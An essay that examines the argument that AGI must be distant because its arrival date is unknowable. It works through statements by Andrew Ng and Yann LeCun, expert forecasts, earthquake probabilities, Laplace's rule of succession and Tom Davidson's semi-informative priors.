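# Inferring that AI is distant from the fact that its arrival date is unknowable

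## The argument and its best-known examples

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Researchers disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and people with very different expectations agree that no one can know the date. Some of them conclude from this uncertainty that AGI must be a long way off, and therefore that nobody needs to prepare for it yet. People rarely work this argument out in full and more often state it in a sentence or two of an interview, as in the best-known example.

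### Ng and the population of Mars

In February 2015, a reporter from the website Fusion asked Andrew Ng about the fear, voiced by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, that AI could wipe out humanity. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". The article survives on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, and the robotics news site Robohub (2015) listed it on 27 February.

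In Ng's comparison, people may have colonised Mars hundreds of years from now, and the colonists may be dying in a crowded, polluted colony. Someone could ask how anyone can fail to care about them. Ng answered that working on the problem today is not productive.

Ng followed his quip about Mars with a more important remark. He said that AI might turn evil in hundreds of years, or maybe thousands, "I don't know", and that this is so far away that he does not know how to work on it productively. He is claiming that he does not know the date, that the date is distant, and that work now is pointless.

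When Ng said "I don't know," he was undecided only between hundreds of years and thousands, so he had already ruled out the next several decades. The reporter had asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas, and the reporter remarked in print that this did not answer the question.

In the Fusion interview, Ng's figure of hundreds or thousands of years is for an AI that turns evil, and AGI might come sooner. But in Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he says that general intelligence itself might take hundreds or thousands of years and that nobody sees a clear way to get there.

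Ng repeated the Mars line often. Higginbotham (2016) heard it at a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016 and reported it in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. Ng added there that he did not object to committees studying the matter but did not want to sit on one. He also opened a Quora answer with the line during his time at Baidu, which HuffPost reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. In that answer he calls the danger a phantom that is already drawing resources away from real problems. A few lines earlier he writes that everyone in the field hopes for a technological breakthrough and that "none of us can predict when there will be one".

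Those two statements are hard to reconcile. If human-level AI depends on new ideas, as Ng told Fusion, and no one can predict when new ideas will come, then no one can say that they will not come soon. A reader commenting under V_V (2016), *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, reported the same tension more bluntly, saying that Ng thinks human-level AI is ridiculously far away and also thinks it useless to predict more than five years ahead. That report is second-hand, and Ng might not accept the wording. Anyone who did hold both opinions would need to explain how they can tell that AGI will not arrive in the sixth year, or by the thirtieth.

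### LeCun: never say never, but don't worry now

Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, said something similar in 2015 to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The subject was the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will set off a runaway acceleration of technology. The interviewer supposed that LeCun did not expect people to be downloading their consciousness into computers within 30 years, and LeCun agreed that it would not happen soon. When the interviewer suggested that it might never happen, LeCun objected that one can't say never, because technology is advancing quickly and accelerating. He then distinguished things worth worrying about today from things so far out that people can write science fiction about them but have no reason to worry "just now".

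LeCun was talking about uploading minds, a stranger prospect than AGI, so his remark is not an estimate of when AGI will arrive. But like Ng, he first admits that the future is uncertain, then places the event far away and concludes that we don't need to worry yet.

LeCun's own estimates for AI were much nearer than centuries. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a half-joking Facebook post in which LeCun calls an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and says any risk of one is still a few decades away. In 2023 he and Ng recorded a conversation, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, to oppose a call for AI developers to pause for six months the training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. LeCun said he had no doubt that AI would equal or surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent some time in the next few decades. He still thought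 it premature to discuss how to make such systems safe, arguing that nobody can design seatbelts for a car that does not exist.

LeCun's argument differs from Ng's, although it reaches the same conclusion. In 2023 LeCun was confident of the date to within a few decades, so he argued from the lack of a blueprint rather than from ignorance of the date. By February 2026, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026), he was describing AGI as still years off. That October he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His reason, which had nothing to do with dates, was that the year's incidents of AI agents acting on their own came from leaky, badly designed sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them), and that such incidents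 were totally preventable.

### What Ng says now

Ng's figures for AGI have varied a good deal. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter to readers of his newsletter *The Batch*, he writes that there is "no telling if or when" AGI will exist, though he believes that some combination of learning algorithms will get there someday. He makes no claim there about how distant it is. Another letter, *AGI Progress Report*, describes the previous year's advances as one year of progress in what might be a 50- or 100-year journey, and in the next paragraph places AGI in an "indeterminate future". By the 2023 conversation with LeCun, his figure was 30 or 50 years, "and then maybe we'll have some sort of AGI", though he cautioned that it is hard to know how things will go until the field is closer.

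In 2015, Ng declined to discuss the 40-year period that the Fusion reporter asked about, which ran to 2055. The lower of his 2023 figures, 30 years, falls within that period, in 2053. He kept to the longer scale for an AI that escapes and overpowers everyone, calling it implausible for decades, maybe centuries, maybe longer.

Since then, Ng has continued to describe AGI as decades away. In Business Insider's *AI companies that say AGI is close are using dubious definitions* (2024), he said he hoped to see AGI "in our lifetime" but wasn't sure he would. In his November 2025 letter, *Don't Believe The Hype!*, he wrote that AGI is "still decades away or longer". He gave his fullest recent statement in an interview that Fast Company posted on 27 February 2026 as *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away*. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026) quotes the main passage,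 in which he says the field is closer than before but still "many decades away from an AI that matches human intelligence".

Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis. He sets no condition on cost. His definition is stricter than the one at the head of this section in that it requires *any* task rather than virtually any. He complains that companies lower the bar to announce AGI within a year or two, and he is right that a date means little without a definition.

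Ng's estimate of "many decades" is for AGI as he defines it, but the test he has proposed does not quite match that definition. In January 2026, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, he proposed a "Turing-AGI Test". A judge designs several days of work that a person could do remotely on a computer with a browser and Zoom, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The test doesn't include physical tasks such as driving a truck, so a system could pass it and still fall short of Ng's definition, perhaps by many years.

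Ng has not softened his view on extinction. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that he told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that the warnings are "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry stokes them to win publicity and shape regulation. But his reasons have changed since the Mars remark. His December 2023 statement to the US Senate, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, gives a sample calculation of the risk over the next 100 years. He put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at under 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems fail to catch it at under 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means at under 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give a risk of under 1 in 10 million.

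Ng called the calculation hypothetical, a demonstration of method, and admitted that its assumptions were debatable. It covers a century, which on most of the figures he has given since 2023 is long enough for AGI to arrive and be in use for decades. The risk comes out tiny because he thinks each step is unlikely, and AGI's distance has little to do with it. In 2015 he gave distance as his reason, so a critic who refutes the argument from distance answers his 2015 position but hardly addresses his Senate statement.

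### The argument step by step

The argument has three steps if we remove the reference to Mars and replace "evil AI" with AGI. Each "so" depends on a premise that people who use the argument rarely state, which the list gives in italics.

1. No one can know when AGI will arrive.

   *Missing premise: if no one can know when something will arrive, it will not arrive for a long time.*

2. So AGI is far off.

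   *Missing premise: if something is far off, preparing for it now achieves nothing that preparing later would not achieve as well.*

3. So preparation can wait.

The distance inference moves from "no one can know when AGI will arrive" to "it will not arrive for a long time". It needs the premise that an event is far off if no one can know its date, which looks odd when written out. No one can know when the next large earthquake will strike California, and nobody concludes that it is centuries away. Yet the inference sounds reasonable in conversation, which suggests that listeners are relying on a better premise. They may feel that whoever predicts a dramatic change has to prove it, or they may simply expect the world to go on as it is. Critics call a closely related inference, from "this is uncertain" to "this is safe", the "safe uncertainty fallacy".

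Ng comes closer to stating the premise behind the last step. He says the problem is so far away that he does not know how to work on it productively, in effect claiming that distant problems offer nothing concrete to work on. This is at least a reason, and it can be tested against cases. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to it, using the Mars comparison to argue against Ng.

Only part of the argument can fairly be attributed to Ng. He says that no one can date AGI, that it is distant, and that addressing it now is futile, but he never says that it is distant *because* no one can date it, and he has technical reasons for expecting it late. A listener who hears the three claims without those reasons can easily take the first as support for the second.

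A bad inference can also have a true conclusion. Someone in the Sahara who reasons that tomorrow will be dry because nobody can predict the weather will be right nearly every day, but only because the Sahara gets so little rain, which the reasoning never mentions. Similarly, AGI may be many decades away even if the distance inference fails, but believing so would then require other reasons.

### Distribution, median and prior

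Talk of "far off" gets clearer with three terms from the study of probability, and one survey is enough to explain them. PYMNTS cites a study that researchers from AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn published in October 2025. The AI experts in it gave a 10% probability that, by 2027, it would be feasible to build AI that performs all tasks better and more cheaply than humans. For 2047 they gave 50%. (That is a higher bar than AGI, which only has to match humans at no greater cost.)

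A distribution assigns a probability to each possible arrival date, including "never". The experts' two numbers give a rough distribution: 10% for the years up to 2027, 40% for 2028 to 2047, and 50% for everything later, including "never". The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely, here 2047. A prior is the probability that a person assigns before considering the detailed evidence. Suppose a newcomer assigns 20% to arrival by 2047, then studies the evidence and comes to agree with the experts. Her prior was 20%, and the evidence raised her probability to 50%. She still does not know when such AI will arrive, and she would contradict herself if she said it was certainly far off.

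## What it means to say that no one can know the date

People who say that no one can know when AGI will arrive may mean that nobody can name the year, that informed people disagree about the odds, that the term "AGI" is too vague to put a date on, or that any probability given for its arrival is meaningless. Almost everyone accepts that nobody can name the year. The claim that any probability is meaningless is far stronger, and few of its proponents hold to it consistently.

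### Nobody can name the day

Earthquake scientists cannot give the date of a major earthquake, but they can calculate the probability that a significant one will strike a particular area within a certain number of years. The US Geological Survey's *ShakeAlert* (2018) states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and that the agency's staff do not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. By its definition, a prediction must give the date and time, the place and the magnitude.

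That probability is high for the San Francisco Bay region. Aagaard, Blair and colleagues (2016), in *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043*, reported a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater before 2043. The San Francisco Chronicle recently asked the USGS to update the figure, which is now 74.1% for the next three decades, according to Quarnstrom (2026) in *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake*. The probability rose because no such earthquake has occurred and stress has kept building along the faults.

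In ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the seismologist Lucy Jones said of the new figure, "It could go another hundred years, it could be tomorrow." Her remark and the 74.1% are both correct. If the chance were the same every year, 74.1% over 30 years would be about 4.4% a year, and the median wait would be about 15 years. A resident who heard only Jones's remark and concluded that the earthquake was far off would be badly mistaken. The USGS treats the lack of predictions as a reason to work on safer buildings.

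AGI forecasters have nothing like the fault maps and records of past earthquakes that seismologists use, so their probabilities deserve much less trust. But the earthquake example shows that an event can be likely in the next 30 years even when no one knows the day it will happen, though it can equally be unlikely.

### Informed people disagree about the odds

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. The philosopher Toby Ord collects several in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). In early 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. These are different events, which may explain some of the gap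 but probably not all of it.

Ord thinks the right response is a broad distribution, because too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be confident that their own camp is closer to the truth. He also points out that many of the experts are themselves very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, considers 2028 the most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval (which leaves out the earliest and latest 10%) runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

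Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects are large enough to change civilisation, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Disagreement among experts about when AGI will arrive spreads the probability toward both earlier and later dates. Suppose two equally credible experts give AGI an 80% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2040. A listener with no reason to prefer either should end up near the average, 45%. If she concludes instead that AGI is far off "because even the experts disagree", she has sided with the second expert and ignored the first. She may have good reasons to trust the second expert more, but then her conclusion rests on those reasons rather than on the disagreement.

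Ord says officials who pick whichever credible date suits them are like the mayor of a town beside a volcano. The mayor hears that there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year. The experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, so he carries on as if it will.

### The term is too vague to date

Ord uses a story to answer people who say it is pointless to ask when "AGI" will arrive because the term has no agreed meaning. Hikers in a valley see a mountain rising into the clouds. They discuss what it will be like inside the cloud, and they take ropes because they expect poor visibility. Hours later they notice a faint haze and wonder whether they are in the cloud yet. Soon they can see only ten metres ahead, and visibility keeps gradually falling. They never cross a sharp boundary, but at some point they are clearly inside the cloud, and later they are clearly above it.

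In the story, the cloud is AGI and the clear air above it is superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The word "cloud" helped the hikers decide what to pack when they were in the valley, but it became much less useful once they were in the haze. Ord thinks AI is already "a bit misty". He mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the best current AI should count as AGI. He would set the bar somewhat higher, but grants that the question is debatable.

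Because the term "AGI" is vague, its arrival date is uncertain by roughly the length of the period in which people could reasonably disagree about whether it has arrived. That vagueness gives no reason to think the period is far off. If anything, arguments over whether it has already begun are a sign that it is near. A person who considers the term too vague to date cannot also claim that AGI is distant, since on the loosest definitions it is already here.

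Forecasters can remove the vagueness by choosing a test, but they may then forecast something that matters less. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition so weak that the forecast meant little for policy.

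Definitions can also err in the other direction. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor consider AGI defined as a system that can perform all economically valuable tasks. When machines take over a task, its value tends to fall and people move on to other work, so the list of valuable tasks keeps shifting toward work that machines can't yet do. On that definition, AGI might stay far off even while machines took over every job that exists today, so people couldn't conclude from its distance that their jobs were safe.

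Ord avoids much of the trouble by asking about AI's effects. His example thresholds are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These thresholds are still rough, but a planner can use them.

### No probability means anything

The economist Frank Knight supplied the usual vocabulary for this claim in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used *risk* for cases where people can work out the odds, either from the symmetry of a die or from records of many similar cases, as a fire insurer does, and *uncertainty* for cases too unlike any other for such odds to exist. The arrival of AGI, which has never happened before, looks like uncertainty in Knight's sense. But in his explanation of business profits, entrepreneurs who face uncertainty that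 no insurer will take on still form a judgement and commit their money, without assuming that whatever they cannot calculate must be a long way off.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason why discoveries in particular might be impossible to forecast. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods, he said, since anyone who could say today what scientists will find out tomorrow would already have found it out. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. The physicist David Deutsch developed the idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he uses the word "prophecy" for claims to know things that depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

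This argument is stronger against predicting what people will discover than against predicting when. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore could not have described how the chips of 1975 would work, but he made a good forecast of how many components they would hold. The argument applies to AGI only if AGI needs new ideas. If existing methods and more computing power are enough, the remaining work is closer to engineering.

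Where the argument applies, as it does to the breakthrough that Ng said none of us can predict, it counts against late dates as much as early ones. Deutsch seems to have accepted this. In a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, he wrote that AGI might be a single idea away, although that idea would have to be one of the best ever.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical case. They criticize estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but parts of their argument also apply to dates. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic.

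One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from these cases whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

Another way to make a forecast is to reason from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Some AI forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as the human brain and use that to estimate when it will arrive, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far shakier.

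That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 was 3%. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38%. Estimates of dates can also change with the way the question is framed. Katja Grace and colleagues reported in 2017 that AI researchers' median estimate was 44 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but 121 years when the question was about automating every occupation.

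Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record cannot show whom to trust on very rare events. They imagine a forecaster F who always knows the true probability and a forecaster G who also knows it but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. On those events, F's average advantage is about 0.01 under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. Over all events it is roughly 0.0001, which is so small compared with the effect of luck that a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing F ahead. Under the Brier score, another common measure, the number is about a trillion.

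The difficulty of checking very small probabilities, such as one in a million, hardly applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Forecasters tend to give AGI a substantial chance of arriving within a few decades, and many smaller milestones can be used to check their accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and say that getting them right is evidence of skill.

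The checks do find errors. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reports that superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so that July. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a product manager at Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that numbers make forecasters accountable in this way.

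### Why this view rules out "far off" as well

Saying that AGI is far off means saying that it probably won't arrive in the next few decades, which is a statement of probability even without a number. Anyone who believes that probabilities for AGI are meaningless therefore can't consistently call it far off, or use "soon", "unlikely" or "not in our lifetime" to describe its arrival.

It is easy to say that no one can know the date and still forecast it. In an online discussion of whether AGI could arrive by 2032, one participant cited Deutsch to show that nobody can predict new science. The same person had called it extremely unlikely that a new approach to AI would get from first conception to working AGI within seven years. Another participant pointed out that "nobody can know how long it will take" is no reason to believe this. The first then explained that the estimate came from intuition,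 formed by watching AI progress. Intuition may be a respectable source, but an estimate based on it is still a forecast.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. He wrote to warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, even though he could not have said that the first one would be ready for testing in six years.

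Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a unique event can in principle be given a probability, so they do not hold the extreme view. They object that estimates of extinction risk lack good evidence and that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of them. They can therefore make forecasts of their own without contradicting themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology* they expect AI's transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades, and describe this as the median outcome. They base this forecast on the slow spread of earlier technologies, a kind of reason that the inference from "unknowable" to "distant" lacks.

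Narayanan and Kapoor have less support for their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting under the 2024 essay asked whether uncertainty doesn't apply equally to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about which policies raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions would concentrate powerful AI in a few hands and leave society exposed if a safeguard failed, but that is also a judgement about likelihood.

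*AI as Normal Technology* advises governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including that the risk is negligible. It calls the general approach resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. Many of the measures are what it calls "no regret" policies, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and a duty to report serious incidents. It recommends other measures, such as promoting open models, more cautiously, because these would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one appeared. A follow-up from the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), discusses ways to improve resilience without extraordinary government powers.

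Two of the best-known critics of probability estimates about AI recommend early preparation, most of which governments can start now. People usually draw the opposite conclusion from "no one can know".

### "I don't see how to do it"

If ignorance gives no support to the view that AGI is far off, we need another explanation for why so many experts have felt sure of it. In 2017, Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, suggested that researchers who called AGI decades away were mostly reporting that they did not see how to build it with the tools they had. But not seeing how to do something feels the same fifty years before a breakthrough as it does two years before. Wilbur Wright and Ernest Rutherford both misjudged their own fields in this way. Yudkowsky did not claim that a breakthrough must be close whenever experts say "fifty years", since people also say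 it when it is true.

Yudkowsky added that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while most experts can judge only from what they themselves know. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago. Fermi could foresee this three months earlier because he was running the work. Yudkowsky suggests that it probably still seemed fifty years away to a physicist outside the project.

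At a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they tentatively gave two answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50 and 60%, and within months a new paper reported about 70%.

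The panel could fairly reply that it is easier to rule out AGI for two years than to find the easiest task that AI still won't be able to do by then. A builder can be sure that a cathedral won't be finished this year without knowing how many bricks his crew will lay tomorrow, because he has the plans and can see how much is left to build. The panel had no such plans for AGI, and it was ruling AGI out for decades rather than two years.

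A reader of Yudkowsky's essay illustrated the point with a player who rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The first roll always happens, and 19 times out of 20 it leaves the player where he started, so the expected number of rolls, E, satisfies E = 1 + (19/20)E, which gives E = 20. The expected wait is still twenty rolls after fifty failures, and even just before the winning roll, when the true wait is one. The player knows in advance that his estimate will be too high at that point, but he makes no mistake in holding it, because he has no evidence that the 1 is coming.

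The average also overstates the typical wait, because a few very long runs pull it up. The 1 appears within fourteen rolls slightly more than half the time. AI research differs from the die because ideas and computing power accumulate, as stress does along a fault, and because nobody knows the chance of AI arriving in any given period.

Another reader, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, objected that the absence of visible progress is still evidence, even if weak. That is right, and we can work out how weak the evidence is. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is less than five years away, then looks for a clear path to it and sees none. If she would see no path 80% of the time when AGI is that near, and 95% of the time when it is further off, her estimate should fall only to about 27%.

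Now suppose she works inside the leading project, where she would miss the path only 30% of the time if AGI were near. If she sees no path, her probability that AGI is near should fall to about 12%. A researcher's "I don't see how" is stronger evidence when she would be more likely to see a path if there were one.

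## What ignorance by itself implies about the date

Suppose a person knows only that researchers have been trying to build AGI for seventy years and have not succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, which turns a record of this kind into a probability, gives AGI about a 22% chance of arriving within the next twenty years. The rule has a serious flaw when people apply it to inventions, and correcting the flaw lowers the figure, though not to zero.

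### Laplace's rule

Laplace used the example of someone who knows no astronomy, has seen the sun rise every day so far, and wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. If she takes the fraction of past days on which it rose, she gets 100%, even after only three days of watching. The same method gives AGI a probability of zero for ever, because it has not arrived in any year so far. It would also have given the aeroplane a probability of zero on the day before the first flight.

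Laplace assumed instead that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that before the first attempt all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that someone who has already seen n failures will see m more:

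(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Unless AGI is already here, as a few people say, they have gone about seventy years without building it. With n = 70 and m = 20, the chance of no success by 2046 is 71/91, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of success.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an easier way to remember the rule, which is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before counting. Seventy real failures then become 71 failures and one success, so the chance of success next year is 1 in 72. This yearly chance, given no earlier success, is called the hazard rate, and under Laplace's rule it falls with each failure. After twenty more failures it would be 1 in 92.

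The chance that AGI will have arrived reaches 50% after 71 more years, in 2097, but it is already more than one in five by 2046. A person who heard only the median might reasonably call AGI far off, and most listeners would then rule out its arrival by 2046.

Whether each attempt is a month, a year or a decade matters a great deal at the start of a project but makes little difference now. Seven failed decades give a 20% chance that AI arrives in the next two decades, and 840 failed months give a 22% chance for the next 240 months.

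### Davidson's correction

Tom Davidson wrote *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. His definition of AGI is in substance the one given at the start of this report, including the condition on cost. He began with Laplace's rule, which gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 after 64 failed years up to 2020, but he then rejected the rule.

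He then applied the rule to the position of the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956. With no failures yet on record, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. If each month counts as an attempt instead of each year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. Nobody should have believed this at the time, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Laplace's rule assumes ignorance even of that fact.

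The excess optimism of Laplace's rule never fully disappears. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is the record of failures so far. A sensible person in 1956 had a second reason, that such projects are usually slow, and it still applies today. Including it lowers the estimate for every later year.

Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's rule with a more general one that takes four inputs:

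- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 50%.
- The *number of virtual successes* controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.
- The *regime start-time* is the date from which failures count as evidence, usually 1956.
- The *trial definition* is what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.

A coin example shows why the number of virtual successes matters. Suppose one person has tossed a coin for years and found it fair, while another has never seen it before. Both put the chance of heads at 50%. After ten tails in a row, the first person still puts the chance of heads on the next toss at about 50%, while the second, if she follows Laplace, puts it at 1 in 12.

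Davidson wanted failures to move the estimate by a moderate amount. If someone starts out thinking AGI has a 1-in-100 chance each year and then sees a century of failure, her estimate falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success. He found that reasonable and used one virtual success for most of his work. With a tenth of a virtual success, the estimate would fall to 1 in 1,100, and with ten it would fall only to 1 in 110.

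The first-trial probability affects the answer more than any other input. Davidson chose it using base rates, or how often something has happened in similar cases. He thought the most relevant cases were ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he discounted it and conservatively estimated a 25% chance of success within a hundred years. That corresponds to a 1-in-300 chance in the first year.

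He got different figures from other reference classes. A famous open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that he put the yearly chance of one, and therefore of AGI, below 1 in 130. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a yearly chance of AGI between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess.

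### Why seventy years of failure prove so little

With one virtual success, Davidson's rule reduces to a short formula. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/N, then after n failed years the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (n + m + N − 1)

Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's rule again. For the 1-in-300 case, with 64 failures up to 2020 and 16 years until 2036, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%.

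The failures account for little of that low figure. By the same formula, someone in 1956 who gave AGI a 1 in 300 chance of arriving in the first year would have given it a 5.1% chance of arriving within 16 years. The 64 failures since then lowered her estimate for a 16-year period by less than one percentage point.

| Chance of success in the first year | Median wait, as seen in 1956 | Chance of success in the first 16 years | Chance of success in 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
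|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 94% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 years | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 years | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 years | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure should change a person's forecast a lot only if they expected success in that time. An optimist using Laplace's rule has to cut her estimate from 94% to 20%, while someone who always expected to wait a thousand years learns almost nothing.

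Davidson's most useful finding is probably that a person whose probability of AGI by 2036 was below about 5% could not have got it from the record of failure alone. Unless she had other evidence, she must have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Running the formula backwards shows that a 5% probability requires a median wait, as seen in 1956, of roughly 240 years, and a 1% probability requires roughly 1,500.

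Davidson considered whether counting more failures would avoid this conclusion. People have tried to lighten their work since ancient times, so perhaps the count should start in 5000 BC. Counting every year equally from then cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world, so an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one. When he weighted each year by economic growth, the seven millennia before 1956 added only 220 attempts. The chance of AGI by 2036 was then 5.3%, even with the absurdly high chance of success that Laplace's rule gives the first year.

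He allowed that other evidence could justify a lower figure. Someone who could measure how far AI still had to go, and how fast it was progressing, might show that 2036 was much too early. But her argument would rest on knowledge about AI rather than on the claim that no one can know when it will arrive.

### Davidson's results, and the objections to them

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson repeated the calculation with two other definitions of an attempt: a 1% increase in the total research done, and a 1% increase in the computation developers use for their largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so many attempts would fall before 2036. His central figure rose from 4% to 8% for research and to 15% for computation.

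For his overall estimate, he gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His most cautious inputs gave 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, and his boldest gave 18% and 35%. He chose 2036 so that readers could compare his result with an earlier estimate by his colleague Holden Karnofsky.

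People who think AGI is distant can fairly cite these numbers, since they imply an 80% chance that AGI will arrive after 2100 or never. They would then be arguing from Davidson's base rates, which others can examine and dispute.

Several readers disputed the method itself. One, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, called the approach useless and objected that giving the "first trial" a probability makes no sense because no clear event counts as one. Davidson has a reasonable answer to the objection about trials. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 is another way of expressing a median wait of 299 years, and someone can expect that wait without believing in trials. The complaint that the number is largely a matter of taste is harder to answer. Davidson concedes much of this, saying that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor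 of three or more and that he set the weights by intuition.

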